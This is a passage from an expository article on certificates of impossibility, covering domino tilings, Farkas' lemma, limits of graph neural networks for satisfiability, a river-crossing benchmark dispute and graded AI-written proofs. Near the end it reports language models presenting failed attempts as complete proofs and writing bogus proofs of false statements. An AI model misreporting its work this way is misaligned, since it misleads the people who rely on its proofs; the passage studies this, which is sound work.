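This argument assumes only that the proposer and the budget come from programs that always return an output. It therefore applies both to a program that lists the candidates in order and to a network trained on every proof ever written. It also applies to a proposer that gives up and concludes that there is no answer, since the point at which it gives up acts as a budget. Training changes the order in which candidates are tried, which matters a great deal in practice, because a system that tries the right candidate among its first thousand will find witnesses that plain enumeration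 would not reach in the lifetime of the universe.

The infinitely many wrong answers in the proposition could still be a tiny fraction of all answers, and might concern only problems that nobody would ever ask about. Part (c) also does not apply where a program can decide the question, as it can for satisfiability, or where an argument limits the search, as Euler's did for the divisors of 2³¹ − 1.

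A learned system can also search for a proof that no answer exists. As Kang and Kim note, "this claim has a proof" is a Σ₁ statement even if the claim is Π₁, so the proposer can look for the proof as it would for any other witness. If the checker accepts one, the "no" is as trustworthy as a "yes". If a question is undecidable, both searches will fail on some instances. But many kinds of problem have short, easily checked certificates of impossibility.

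### Two short certificates of impossibility

Removing two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard leaves 62 of its 64 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cover them all? Trying arrangements is slow, and a failed attempt gives little information about the rest. But the colours of the squares show that no arrangement can work, including those nobody has tried. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the remaining board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each.

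The certificate consists of two counts and a one-line argument. However, comparing the counts does not detect every board that is impossible to tile. Removing both neighbours of a corner square and two squares of the corner's colour elsewhere leaves 30 squares of each colour, but no domino can cover the corner. The colour count is therefore *sound*, because every board it rules out is impossible to tile, but not *complete*, because it fails to rule out some impossible boards.

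In 1935 the English mathematician Philip Hall proved a theorem which implies that dominoes cannot cover a board if and only if some set of squares of one colour has fewer distinct neighbours than members. For the original puzzle, the set is all 32 squares of the more common colour, which have only 30 neighbours. For the other board, it is the isolated corner, which has none. Every board that dominoes cannot cover therefore has a certificate no longer than a list of its squares.

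*Farkas' lemma*, named after the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas, provides similar certificates for linear inequalities. Take

x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1, x + y ≤ 1.

Infinitely many pairs of numbers are candidates, so nobody can try them all. But adding the first two inequalities gives x + y ≥ 2, which contradicts the third. In standard form, the third inequality is −x − y ≥ −1, and adding all three gives 0 ≥ 1.

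A finite system of linear inequalities can be written as Ax ≥ b, where x is now the list of unknowns. According to the lemma, the system has no solution in real numbers exactly when there is a list of nonnegative multipliers λ such that λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb > 0. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results then cancels all the unknowns and leaves a false statement about constants. In the example, all three multipliers are 1.

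The lemma covers real numbers, and problems that require whole numbers can escape it. The four clauses used earlier to illustrate satisfiability become inequalities if 1 stands for true, 0 for false and 1 − x for "not x":

x + y ≥ 1, x + (1 − y) ≥ 1, (1 − x) + y ≥ 1, (1 − x) + (1 − y) ≥ 1.

No choice of 0s and 1s satisfies all four, but x = y = ½ does. Because this real-valued solution exists, no list of multipliers can produce a contradiction, even though the formula is unsatisfiable.

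### Why certificates of impossibility may be long

Every unsatisfiable formula has at least one certificate, the table of all its assignments, but that table can be very long. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short certificate, and *coNP* is the class in which every "no" has one. A certificate is short if its length and the time needed to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

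Satisfiability is in NP, because a satisfying assignment for 100 variables is a list of 100 values. Nobody knows whether it is also in coNP. If it is, the two classes are the same, because every question in NP can be translated quickly into a question about satisfiability. Most researchers expect the classes to differ, which would mean that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificate of any kind. A proof of this would also show that P does not equal NP, meaning that some questions in NP cannot be answered quickly, because a record of a quick method's run would be a short certificate for either answer. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes P versus NP as the central open question of theoretical computer science.

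Some impossibility claims can also be proved with a short certificate. One example is the claim that a number has no divisor except 1 and itself. In 1975 the American computer scientist Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate of being prime. Systems of linear inequalities have short certificates in both cases, a solution when one exists and Farkas' multipliers when none does.

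Researchers have proved that certificates must be long in some proof systems. The best-known example uses the *pigeonhole principle*: if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons. For 11 pigeons and 10 holes, a formula can use 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Eleven clauses require every pigeon to have a hole, and 550 forbid any two pigeons from sharing one, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that if the only permitted step is resolution, which combines two clauses into a new one, the shortest proof grows exponentially with the number of holes. Michael Alekhnovich later proved that the chessboard puzzle is also exponentially hard for resolution.

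People find both problems easy because they can count. A resolution proof has no direct way to count, but inequalities provide one. Each pigeon's variables must add up to at least 1, so the total over 11 pigeons is at least 11. Each hole's variables must add up to at most 1, so the total over 10 holes is at most 10. Adding these 21 inequalities gives 10 ≥ 11, a Farkas certificate in which every multiplier is 1. But the method depends on stating each hole's rule as a single inequality. If the rule is instead split into a separate inequality for each pair of pigeons, setting every variable to 1/10 satisfies every inequality.

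Haken's theorem is therefore about resolution as a proof system, and the pigeonhole principle has a short proof in other systems. No amount of training can enable a learned system to produce a short resolution proof of the principle when there are many holes. It would have to work in a richer proof system. A network that only predicts unsatisfiability avoids this limit but supplies no certificate.

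### The claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, two AI companies made a claim about a separate question, how quickly a computer can decide satisfiability. In *3-SAT*, every clause contains at most three variables, each possibly with a "not". The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* is the claim that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula with n variables in time proportional to 2^(εn). Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. In *Exact Complexity and Satisfiability* (Impagliazzo and Paturi, 2013), they explained that they called it a hypothesis rather than a conjecture because they were agnostic about its truth.

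On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of the new algorithms as 2 to the power O(n log log n/√(log n)), an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than n. The algorithms count a formula's satisfying assignments, and a count of zero means that the formula is unsatisfiable. For large enough n, a record of the run would be a certificate of unsatisfiability much shorter than the table of all assignments, but still far too long to put satisfiability in coNP.

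OpenAI reported that its model found the proof on 16 October and that Lean checked it the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker time bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organising an independent review and have asked people not to treat their involvement as certification. Researchers had not independently verified the proofs by the end of October, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

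Papers from November differ in how they treat the result. Brunner and colleagues take the hypothesis to be false, but *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the two preprints as claiming to refute it. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) makes one of its own results conditional on an OpenAI theorem.

Even if the proofs hold up, they will not help anyone solve formulas in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that one family of such algorithms gains nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

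The new algorithm is a kind of witness, since it refutes the claim that no such algorithm exists. But it is much harder to check than a divisor, because someone has to prove that it is correct and fast on every formula.

### Counterexamples from language models

The counterexample to the *Jacobian conjecture*, announced in July 2026, was much easier to check. The conjecture concerns maps that move the points of a space according to polynomial formulas. The *Jacobian determinant* of such a map, calculated from the derivatives of the formulas, measures how the map stretches or flips space near each point. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

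A map with a constant non-zero determinant that sends two different points to the same point would refute the conjecture. The map (x, y) → (x, y + x²) has determinant 1 everywhere, but it has an inverse, (x, y) → (x, y − x²). The map (x, y) → (x², y) sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0), so it has no inverse, but its determinant is 2x, which is not constant.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's language model Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that the map has a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere, sends several points to the same place, and has a formula that fits in a single social media post. To check it, a reader differentiates the three polynomials, confirms that everything except −2 cancels in the determinant, and calculates where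 those points go. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional conjecture, which Ludwig Kraus stated in 1884, remains open.

Over the decades, many people had claimed to prove the conjecture, including the mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, but all the proofs contained subtle errors. Finding such an error requires following a long argument, whereas checking the counterexample takes only a routine calculation. When Monash Lens published its article, Alpöge had not released his prompts or the model's output, but checking the map requires neither.

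OpenAI's disproof of the *unit distance conjecture* is also a refutation by construction, but no single arrangement of points could have been enough. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points forming two unit equilateral triangles with a shared side give five such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+δ) for every fixed δ > 0. One arrangement with many pairs would be compatible with this, since the conjecture concerns what happens as n grows. To refute it, a mathematician or a model has to describe arrangements for arbitrarily large n and prove that, for one fixed δ > 0, they all have at least n^(1+δ) pairs. According to vzocca's *A Discovery by Accident?*, nine mathematicians have checked OpenAI's proof.

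### Searches that improve a bound from one side

Most AI searches for mathematical objects leave the original question open. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses the language model Gemini to write programs that construct such objects, then repeatedly varies the programs to improve the results. In 2025 Terence Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and two DeepMind mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that it slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the rest.

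Many problems of this kind ask for the largest or smallest possible object. One example is to find the maximum number of points that can be marked on a 3 × 3 grid with no three in a straight line. Marking every point except those on one diagonal gives six, and a quick check finds no three in line, so the maximum is *at least* six. To show that it is exactly six, we also need to show that seven is impossible. The grid has only three rows, so marking seven points would put three in the same row. "The maximum is six" therefore combines a Σ₁ claim, which a single drawing establishes, with an impossibility claim, which needs an argument.

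A search like AlphaEvolve's produces constructions, not proofs that nothing better exists. When the problem is to find a maximum, a better construction raises the lower bound but doesn't change the upper bound. It settles the problem only if it reaches an upper bound already proved, and it refutes a conjecture only if the conjecture ruled out a construction that good. On the 36 problems where AlphaEvolve equalled the best known result, that result may be the best possible, or the search may have stopped too soon.

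## Learned systems that judge a problem to have no solution

A search program that runs out of candidates can only report that it found nothing, whereas a trained classifier outputs a verdict on every problem, including "no solution exists". Satisfiability is convenient for studying such verdicts because ordinary solvers can correctly label millions of small formulas.

### NeuroSAT

In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained a network called NeuroSAT to classify logical formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. NeuroSAT is a *graph neural network*, meaning its input is a set of nodes joined by edges.

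A *literal* is a variable or its negation, such as x or "not x". NeuroSAT's graph has one node for each literal and one for each clause. One kind of edge joins each literal to every clause that contains it, and a second kind joins each literal to its negation. The unsatisfiable formula used earlier, (x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y), (not x or not y), becomes a graph with four literal nodes, four clause nodes, eight edges of the first kind and two of the second. The graph leaves out the names of the variables and the order of the clauses, since neither affects whether a formula is satisfiable.

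The network then computes its answer by *message passing*:

1. Every node holds a list of 128 numbers, called a vector. At the start, all literal nodes hold the same vector, and all clause nodes hold another.
2. Each literal sends its clauses a message computed from its vector. Each clause adds up the messages it receives and updates its own vector.
3. Each clause sends a message back to its literals. Each literal adds these up and updates its vector, also taking into account the vector of its negation.
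4. After 26 rounds of steps 2 and 3, the network turns each literal's vector into a single number and averages these numbers. A high average means "satisfiable" and a low one means "unsatisfiable".

All literals share one set of learned parameters and all clauses share another, so the same network can run for any number of rounds on a formula of any size.

Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables. For each formula, the only feedback was a single bit, which labelled it satisfiable or unsatisfiable. To make the formulas in pairs, a generator added random clauses until a conventional solver found that the formula had become unsatisfiable. Every assignment that satisfied the earlier clauses made all the literals in the last clause false, so negating any one of those literals made the formula satisfiable again. The two versions differed in one literal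 out of about a thousand but had opposite labels, so the network could not rely on crude statistics such as the number of clauses.

On new formulas with 40 variables, NeuroSAT was right 85% of the time. It made far more mistakes on satisfiable formulas than on unsatisfiable ones:

| Formulas | Output "satisfiable" | Output "unsatisfiable" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 satisfiable | 73 | 27 |
| 100 unsatisfiable | 4 | 96 |

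### What supports each verdict

When NeuroSAT correctly classifies a satisfiable formula, its output stays low for several rounds and then jumps to a confident "satisfiable". At about the same time, the literals' vectors separate into two clusters. Making the literals in one cluster true and those in the other false, or the reverse, usually satisfies the formula. Selsam and colleagues recovered satisfying assignments this way for 70% of the satisfiable test formulas, nearly as many as the 73% that NeuroSAT classified correctly, although its training data contained no assignments.

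Once checked, such an assignment is a witness, and NeuroSAT's error rate no longer matters.

A verdict of "unsatisfiable" has no such support. On formulas that NeuroSAT classifies as unsatisfiable, the sudden jump never happens, and the output stays at a low-confidence "unsatisfiable" for as long as the network runs. This output means only that the network has not found a satisfying assignment so far, like the "no" that Kang and Kim's system gives when its budget runs out. On satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, NeuroSAT solved fewer than 10% in 26 rounds, but 25% when it ran for about four times as long. The longer run found assignments that stopping at round 26 would have missed, but it still left three-quarters of these formulas unsolved.

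In the table, 27 of the 123 "unsatisfiable" verdicts (22%) are wrong, compared with 5% of the "satisfiable" ones. These percentages depend on the proportion of formulas that are satisfiable. If 90% were satisfiable and NeuroSAT's error rates on each type of formula stayed the same, about 72% of its "unsatisfiable" verdicts would be wrong.

Selsam and colleagues described NeuroSAT as vastly less reliable than the best conventional solvers. Li, Guo and Si (2023) later retrained it in *G4SATBench*, where it was 96% accurate on similar formulas with up to 40 variables but only 78% accurate on those with 40 to 200.

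### A network that finds small contradictions

The asymmetry comes partly from the training data. Selsam and colleagues trained the same type of network on a second set of formulas, in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three contradictions, ranging from three to nine clauses. Two of these contradictions expressed the pigeonhole principle, one with two pigeons for one hole and the other with three pigeons for two holes. The resulting network, NeuroUNSAT, classified every test formula correctly.

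This time the system confidently output "unsatisfiable". In 98% of cases, the vectors for the literals involved in the contradiction formed their own cluster, so a user could locate the contradiction. Locating it helps prove unsatisfiability, because adding clauses to a contradictory set cannot make it satisfiable. The version with three pigeons and two holes has nine clauses and only six variables, so checking the 64 possible assignments to those variables is enough to prove that the whole formula is unsatisfiable, even if it has 40 variables.

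But an unsatisfiable formula need not contain a small contradiction, let alone one of these three. Selsam and colleagues did not expect NeuroUNSAT to work on other contradictions. As far as they could tell, it had memorised these three patterns, and there was no evidence that it had learned a general way to prove unsatisfiability. Its perfect test score therefore applies to formulas built around those patterns.

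### Local search and complete search

Some conventional solvers are *complete*, meaning they can settle every formula, given enough time. One method is to pick a variable, try both of its values and simplify the formula each time. In the four-clause example, either value of x leaves the clauses (y) and (not y), which contradict each other, so the formula has no solution.

A *local search* solver starts from a random assignment and keeps repairing it. WalkSAT, a well-known one, picks a clause that the assignment violates, flips one of the variables in that clause and repeats. If it starts the four-clause example with x and y both true, it might flip y, then x, then y, then x, and return to where it began. It can keep flipping variables forever without showing that no solution exists.

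Chen and Yang (2019), in *Graph Neural Reasoning May Fail in Certifying Boolean Unsatisfiability*, argued that networks like NeuroSAT resemble incomplete solvers. Complete solvers change the formula by removing or adding clauses, whereas message passing uses the same graph in every round. Chen and Yang concluded that a network applying the same update rule in every round cannot reproduce complete solvers. They also showed how to choose update rules that make message passing carry out WalkSAT, an incomplete solver. Clause nodes record whether they are satisfied, random numbers select a literal from a violated clause, and that literal exchanges vectors with its negation.

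The first part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because a clause's vector could record that the clause no longer matters, which would have the same effect as deleting it. Adding clauses is harder, because there is no node to store a new one. Showing that a network can imitate WalkSAT also does not rule out that it can do something else. Chen and Yang said that they did not claim to have proved that graph networks cannot establish unsatisfiability, and that the question remained open.

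Some experimental evidence supports their view. Li and colleagues extracted an assignment from the vectors after each round and compared it with the previous one. In the early rounds, the networks changed many variables at once and the number of violated clauses fell sharply. Later the assignment settled, sometimes while still violating a few clauses. This resembles a greedy local search, except that such searches normally change one variable at a time. The same pattern appeared in a network trained only to output a verdict.

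Yang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Neural Reasoning for 2-Quantified Boolean Formula Solvers*, tried a harder problem in which a solver has to deal with unsatisfiability. A formula of this kind is true if, for every setting of one group of variables, some setting of a second group satisfies all the clauses. For example, "for every x and y there is a z such that (x or z) and (y or not z)" is false, because if x and y are both false, z would have to be both true and false. A setting of the first group that refutes the formula is a kind of witness, but checking it means showing that the remaining formula is unsatisfiable.

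Their networks classified new formulas with 49% to 52% accuracy overall, no better than chance. But the training sets contained at most 160 pairs of formulas, while NeuroSAT had trained on millions of formulas. The failure may have been due as much to a lack of data as to the type of network.

### Formulas that look identical

A firmer result came in 2026, when Peltonen and Wattenhofer, in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026), proved that some limits hold however the network is trained. Their simplest example uses two formulas with three variables each. The first says that

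x₁ = x₃, x₁ ≠ x₂ and x₂ ≠ x₃.

Setting x₁ and x₃ to true and x₂ to false satisfies the first formula. The second formula replaces the last condition with x₂ = x₃. It is unsatisfiable because x₁ would have to both equal x₂ and differ from it.

Each condition takes two clauses. For example, x₁ = x₃ becomes (x₁ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₃). In both formulas, every clause contains two literals and every literal appears in two clauses. All literals start message passing with the same vector, so every clause receives the same total and all clauses end the round with the same vector. Every literal then receives the same total from its clauses and the same vector from its negation, so all literals still match. This repeats in every later round, with the same vectors in both formulas. The final averages are therefore equal, so the network gives both formulas the same verdict and must be wrong about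 one.

More training data or more parameters cannot change this, because the argument holds for any update rule. The problem also affects larger formulas. Peltonen and Wattenhofer define a class in which every clause has three literals and every literal appears in three clauses. Deciding satisfiability for this class is as hard as for formulas in general, yet networks of this kind give the same output for any two formulas in the class that have the same number of variables.

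Some of the more powerful networks compare pairs, triples or larger groups of nodes instead of single nodes. The paper's main theorem shows that no fixed group size is enough to tell every satisfiable formula from every unsatisfiable one. For every n, there is a satisfiable formula and an unsatisfiable formula that a network cannot tell apart by comparing groups of n nodes, and the number of variables in these formulas is proportional to n.

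The proof uses a parity puzzle in which each edge of a connected graph must be given a direction so that every node has an even number of outgoing edges. This is possible exactly when the total number of edges is even. Each edge leaves exactly one node, so the outgoing edges at all the nodes add up to that total, and even numbers cannot add up to an odd one. One formula expresses this puzzle. The other differs only in counting one edge as outgoing at both ends, which raises the total by one and reverses the answer. Any small part of one formula looks like a small part of the other, just as no small part of the chessboard with two missing corners shows that dominoes cannot cover it. Peltonen and Wattenhofer note that closely related formulas are also known to require long resolution proofs.

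Not all hard formulas cause this problem. If a formula's graph can be drawn without crossing edges, comparing groups of four nodes is enough to distinguish it from every other formula, although satisfiability is no easier for such formulas in general. So the hardness of satisfiability does not by itself explain why some pairs are indistinguishable. A network must be able to distinguish a satisfiable formula from an unsatisfiable one to judge both correctly, but it may still learn the wrong verdict for either.

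Peltonen and Wattenhofer also measured how often the limit matters in practice. They took 448 satisfiable formulas from the International SAT Competitions of 2020 to 2025, found the groups of literals that message passing cannot separate, and required all the literals in each group to have the same value. If this made a formula unsatisfiable, no network of this kind could output a satisfying assignment for it. Only 234 of the 448 formulas remained satisfiable. Random formulas nearly always did, usually after three or four rounds. Researchers often train on random formulas because they are easy to generate, so their tests may hide a limit that affects about half of the competition formulas.

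### Linear and integer programs

The same limit affects problems about numbers. In an *integer program*, some unknowns in a system of linear equations and inequalities must be whole numbers, and there is usually a quantity to minimise. The program is *feasible* if some choice of values meets all the conditions. *On Representing Mixed-Integer Linear Programs by Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a pair of programs, each with six unknowns that must be 0 or 1.

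In the first program, the unknowns form a ring, and each neighbouring pair must sum to 1. Alternating 0 and 1 around the ring solves it. In the second program, the unknowns form two separate triangles with the same condition on each pair. Adding the three equations for one triangle gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) = 3, which is impossible for whole numbers because the left side is even. In both programs, every equation has two unknowns and every unknown appears in two equations, so message passing cannot distinguish them.

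If the unknowns may be any real numbers, setting them all to ½ solves both programs, so giving both the same verdict is correct. More generally, when message passing cannot distinguish certain unknowns in a linear program, which allows fractions, replacing their values in a solution with their average gives another solution. Whole-number problems do not permit this averaging. *On Representing Linear Programs by Graph Neural Networks* (2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, showed that suitably built graph networks can predict whether linear programs are feasible.

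For integer programs, Chen and colleagues suggest giving every node an extra random number, so that nodes that looked the same now differ. They tested this on 1,000 integer programs, half of them feasible, that all contained nodes message passing cannot separate. Without the random numbers, networks of every size tested failed to learn which programs were feasible, but with them a large enough network classified all 1,000 correctly.

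This accuracy was measured on the training data, so it shows that a network can represent the right answers, not that it will generalise. The accompanying theorem guarantees only that the probability of error is small on each problem in a finite collection. Random numbers remove the obstacle that makes errors inevitable, but the network still provides no certificate when it judges a problem infeasible.

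### River crossings that nobody can solve

Language models answer in text, so they can reply that a problem has no solution. In 2025, a benchmark that did not allow for this reply caused a public dispute.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested language models that write out long reasoning before answering. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In one, equal numbers of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. The boat cannot cross empty. It held two people for puzzles with two or three actor–agent pairs, and three people for larger ones. The models had to list the moves, and a simulator checked each list. All the models' scores fell to zero as the puzzles grew, which Shojaee and colleagues interpreted as a collapse of reasoning.

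*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing, pointed out that a three-person boat cannot take six or more pairs across the river. The models had scored zero on puzzles that have no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made the same objection and tested models only on solvable sizes. A two-person boat can take at most three pairs, a three-person boat at most five, and a four-person boat any number.

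For six pairs and a three-person boat, there is a short proof of impossibility. Whenever the boat is at the starting bank, at least four agents are there, and whenever it is at the far bank, at least three agents remain at the start. This is true at the beginning, and no crossing can change it:

- If there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs.
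- When the boat leaves the starting bank with all six agents there, it takes at most three. If only four or five are there, at least one must stay behind. There are then agents on both banks before and after the crossing, so the boat must carry complete pairs. It has room for only one pair, so only one agent leaves. In every case, at least three remain.
- When the boat returns and exactly three agents are at the start, it either brings back the other three or leaves at least one on the far bank. In the second case it must again carry one complete pair. In every case, at least four agents are then at the start. If there were already four or more, the return trip cannot reduce the number.

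So the agents can never all get across. The same proof works for any larger number of pairs, with the two minimums raised by one for each extra pair. It fails for five pairs, because three agents can be at the starting bank with the boat and leave together.

A computer can also settle such puzzles by exhaustive search. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same puzzle, counts 2²ⁿ⁺¹ possible arrangements of n pairs and a boat, or 8,192 for six pairs. A program that follows every permitted crossing either reaches the goal or runs out of new arrangements, in which case it has proved that the puzzle has no solution. *River Crossing Problems* (2018), by E. A. Efimova, which Lawsen cites, uses this method on the related puzzle of missionaries and cannibals. With four of each and a two-person boat, there are 26 permitted arrangements. Only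 11 of them can be reached from the start, and the goal is not among them.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They wrote that these need a four-person boat, which changes the structure of the puzzle. They argued that their main finding still held, because most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in February 2025, made valid moves only up to about the fourth. Yet it almost always solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river crossings may be rare on the web and therefore in the training data.

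Lawsen's objection invalidates the scores for six or more pairs. It does not explain the failures at three pairs, because that puzzle has a solution. But those failures are evidence about planning, not about whether the models could tell a possible crossing from an impossible one.

### Misses and false alarms

Lawsen also made the stronger claim that the models received zeros for correctly recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable. The comment gives no transcripts or counts to support this. A score of zero could equally come from a list of illegal moves or an unfinished answer. The prompt asked how the group should cross the river and required a complete list of moves, which implied that a solution existed. The revised Apple paper describes a filter that kept only answers in the requested format. An answer that only declared the puzzle impossible would contain no moves, so the filter might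 have removed it before scoring.

The test must also include solvable puzzles, because a program that answers "impossible" to every puzzle would never miss an unsolvable one. It must count the *false alarms*, cases where the system wrongly declares that a puzzle has no solution. NeuroSAT, for example, missed only 4% of unsatisfiable formulas but raised a false alarm on 27% of satisfiable ones.

The solvable and unsolvable puzzles should also look as similar as possible, as in NeuroSAT's training pairs. This is easy to do with river crossings. A crossing with six pairs and a three-person boat is impossible, but adding one seat or removing one pair makes it possible. A model that associates large numbers with impossibility would do well on the impossible puzzle and badly on the two solvable ones. A model that has memorised the solvability rule could pass all three without being able to justify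 the rule.

Neither the Apple paper nor Lawsen's comment reports such a comparison, so the dispute did not establish how well the models of early 2025 recognised unsolvable puzzles. It is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are several generations newer.

Language models have one advantage over NeuroSAT in that they can give reasons for answering "impossible", such as the argument about the agents left on the starting bank.

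## Proofs that language models write in ordinary mathematical prose

A language model's argument that a puzzle is impossible is written in sentences, like a textbook proof. If every step follows, the argument proves the claim. But a model can write in the same confident style when its argument has a gap, so somebody has to read the argument to find out whether every step follows.

### A valid text and a reliable writer

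The product of any three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 6. At least one of the three is even and one is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by both 2 and 3, and therefore by 6.

The argument fails if "product" is replaced with "sum". A careless writer might argue that at least one of any three consecutive integers is even and one is a multiple of 3, so their sum is divisible by both 2 and 3. The wording hardly changes and the facts about the integers still hold, but the last step is invalid because a sum need not share a divisor with one of its terms. The claim is also false, since 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, which is not divisible by 2.

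As with any certificate, it doesn't matter who or what wrote the argument about products, because no step relies on anything about the writer. The writer's reliability is the share of its proofs on some type of problem that are valid, so the statistical limits described earlier apply to it. A reader who knows only that a model's proofs are valid nine times out of ten can be 90% confident in the next one, but no longer needs that figure after following every step.

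Kang and Kim make the same distinction. They call a system a "lucky guesser" if it is right without having a proof that it will be. They argue that this doesn't matter in mathematics, since a checker can settle whether each candidate is a proof in a number of steps bounded in advance. Their argument is about proofs in a formal language, but a prose proof leaves out steps that the writer expects the reader to supply. The example above doesn't explain why divisibility by 2 and by 3 gives divisibility by 6. The corresponding step for 4 and 6 would fail, since 12 is divisible by both but not by 24. The reader has to judge whether each missing step can be filled in, and readers sometimes judge wrongly.

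A model that writes a valid proof has supplied all that is required to prove the theorem, but the proof establishes the theorem only for people who have a way to tell that it is valid.

### Graded proofs from 2025 and 2026

Many mathematical tests of language models check only the final number, which a model can get right through faulty reasoning. In March 2025 Ivo Petrov and colleagues instead asked several leading models for full proofs of the six problems in that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts marked each attempt out of 7, as in the contest. Their paper, *Proof or Bluff?*, reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the marks and every other model less than 5%. The models usually presented their failed attempts as complete solutions.

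Four months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a score of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, with complete proofs for five of the six problems. The contest's coordinators marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. According to a discussion archived by the Lean community (2025), OpenAI's model had no internet access, could not run code and did not use Lean. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Google's model also worked without tools, although Google had given it a collection of high-quality solutions and some general hints.

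On the hardest problem, OpenAI's model answered "no answer" instead of inventing a proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better*. A model that reports failure is more useful because a larger share of the proofs it offers will be valid. But its five proofs, all valid, are a small sample. Even if the problems had been chosen at random, that record would rule out only error rates above about 45%.

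Research problems are harder to mark. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge written by specialists in the relevant fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. After feedback from experts, the company considered at least five of the ten attempts likely to be correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts had rejected one attempt OpenAI had been confident about and were still assessing several others. Researchers had sometimes prompted the model to clarify or refine its reasoning, so the score reflects some human help.

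### Requests to prove something false

Olympiad proof problems use true statements. Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev tested models by asking them to prove false ones. For their benchmark *BrokenMath* (2025), they used a language model to turn 2025 competition problems into plausible false statements, and had an expert review the results. Replacing "product" with "sum" in the earlier example is a change of this kind.

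GPT-5 did best but still accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Extra instructions and further training lowered the rates, but not to zero. A language model judged the answers, so the figures include some of its errors. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and later models may do better.

Researchers don't know in advance which conjectures are false, so they can't dismiss proofs of the false ones unread. Suppose a mathematician gives a model 100 true conjectures and 100 false ones, and the model finds valid proofs for 60 of the true ones and writes bogus proofs for 29 of the false ones. About a third of the 89 proofs would then be worthless. An easy precaution is to ask separately for a proof and a disproof of each conjecture. If the model supplies both, at least one of them contains a mistake.

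### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had also produced the company's claimed Navier–Stokes proof a month earlier. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, so there are fewer separate advances than manuscripts. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes them as the results that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish.

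The Indian Express reports that nearly all the results came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average amount of computing at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Some results departed from the standard procedure, including one about where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero, which people also edited for readability.

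*New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the prompt included an instruction to resolve each problem in full even if it was "open". This instruction discourages a model from admitting failure, but unlike the requests in *BrokenMath*, it allows the model to refute a conjecture instead of proving it.

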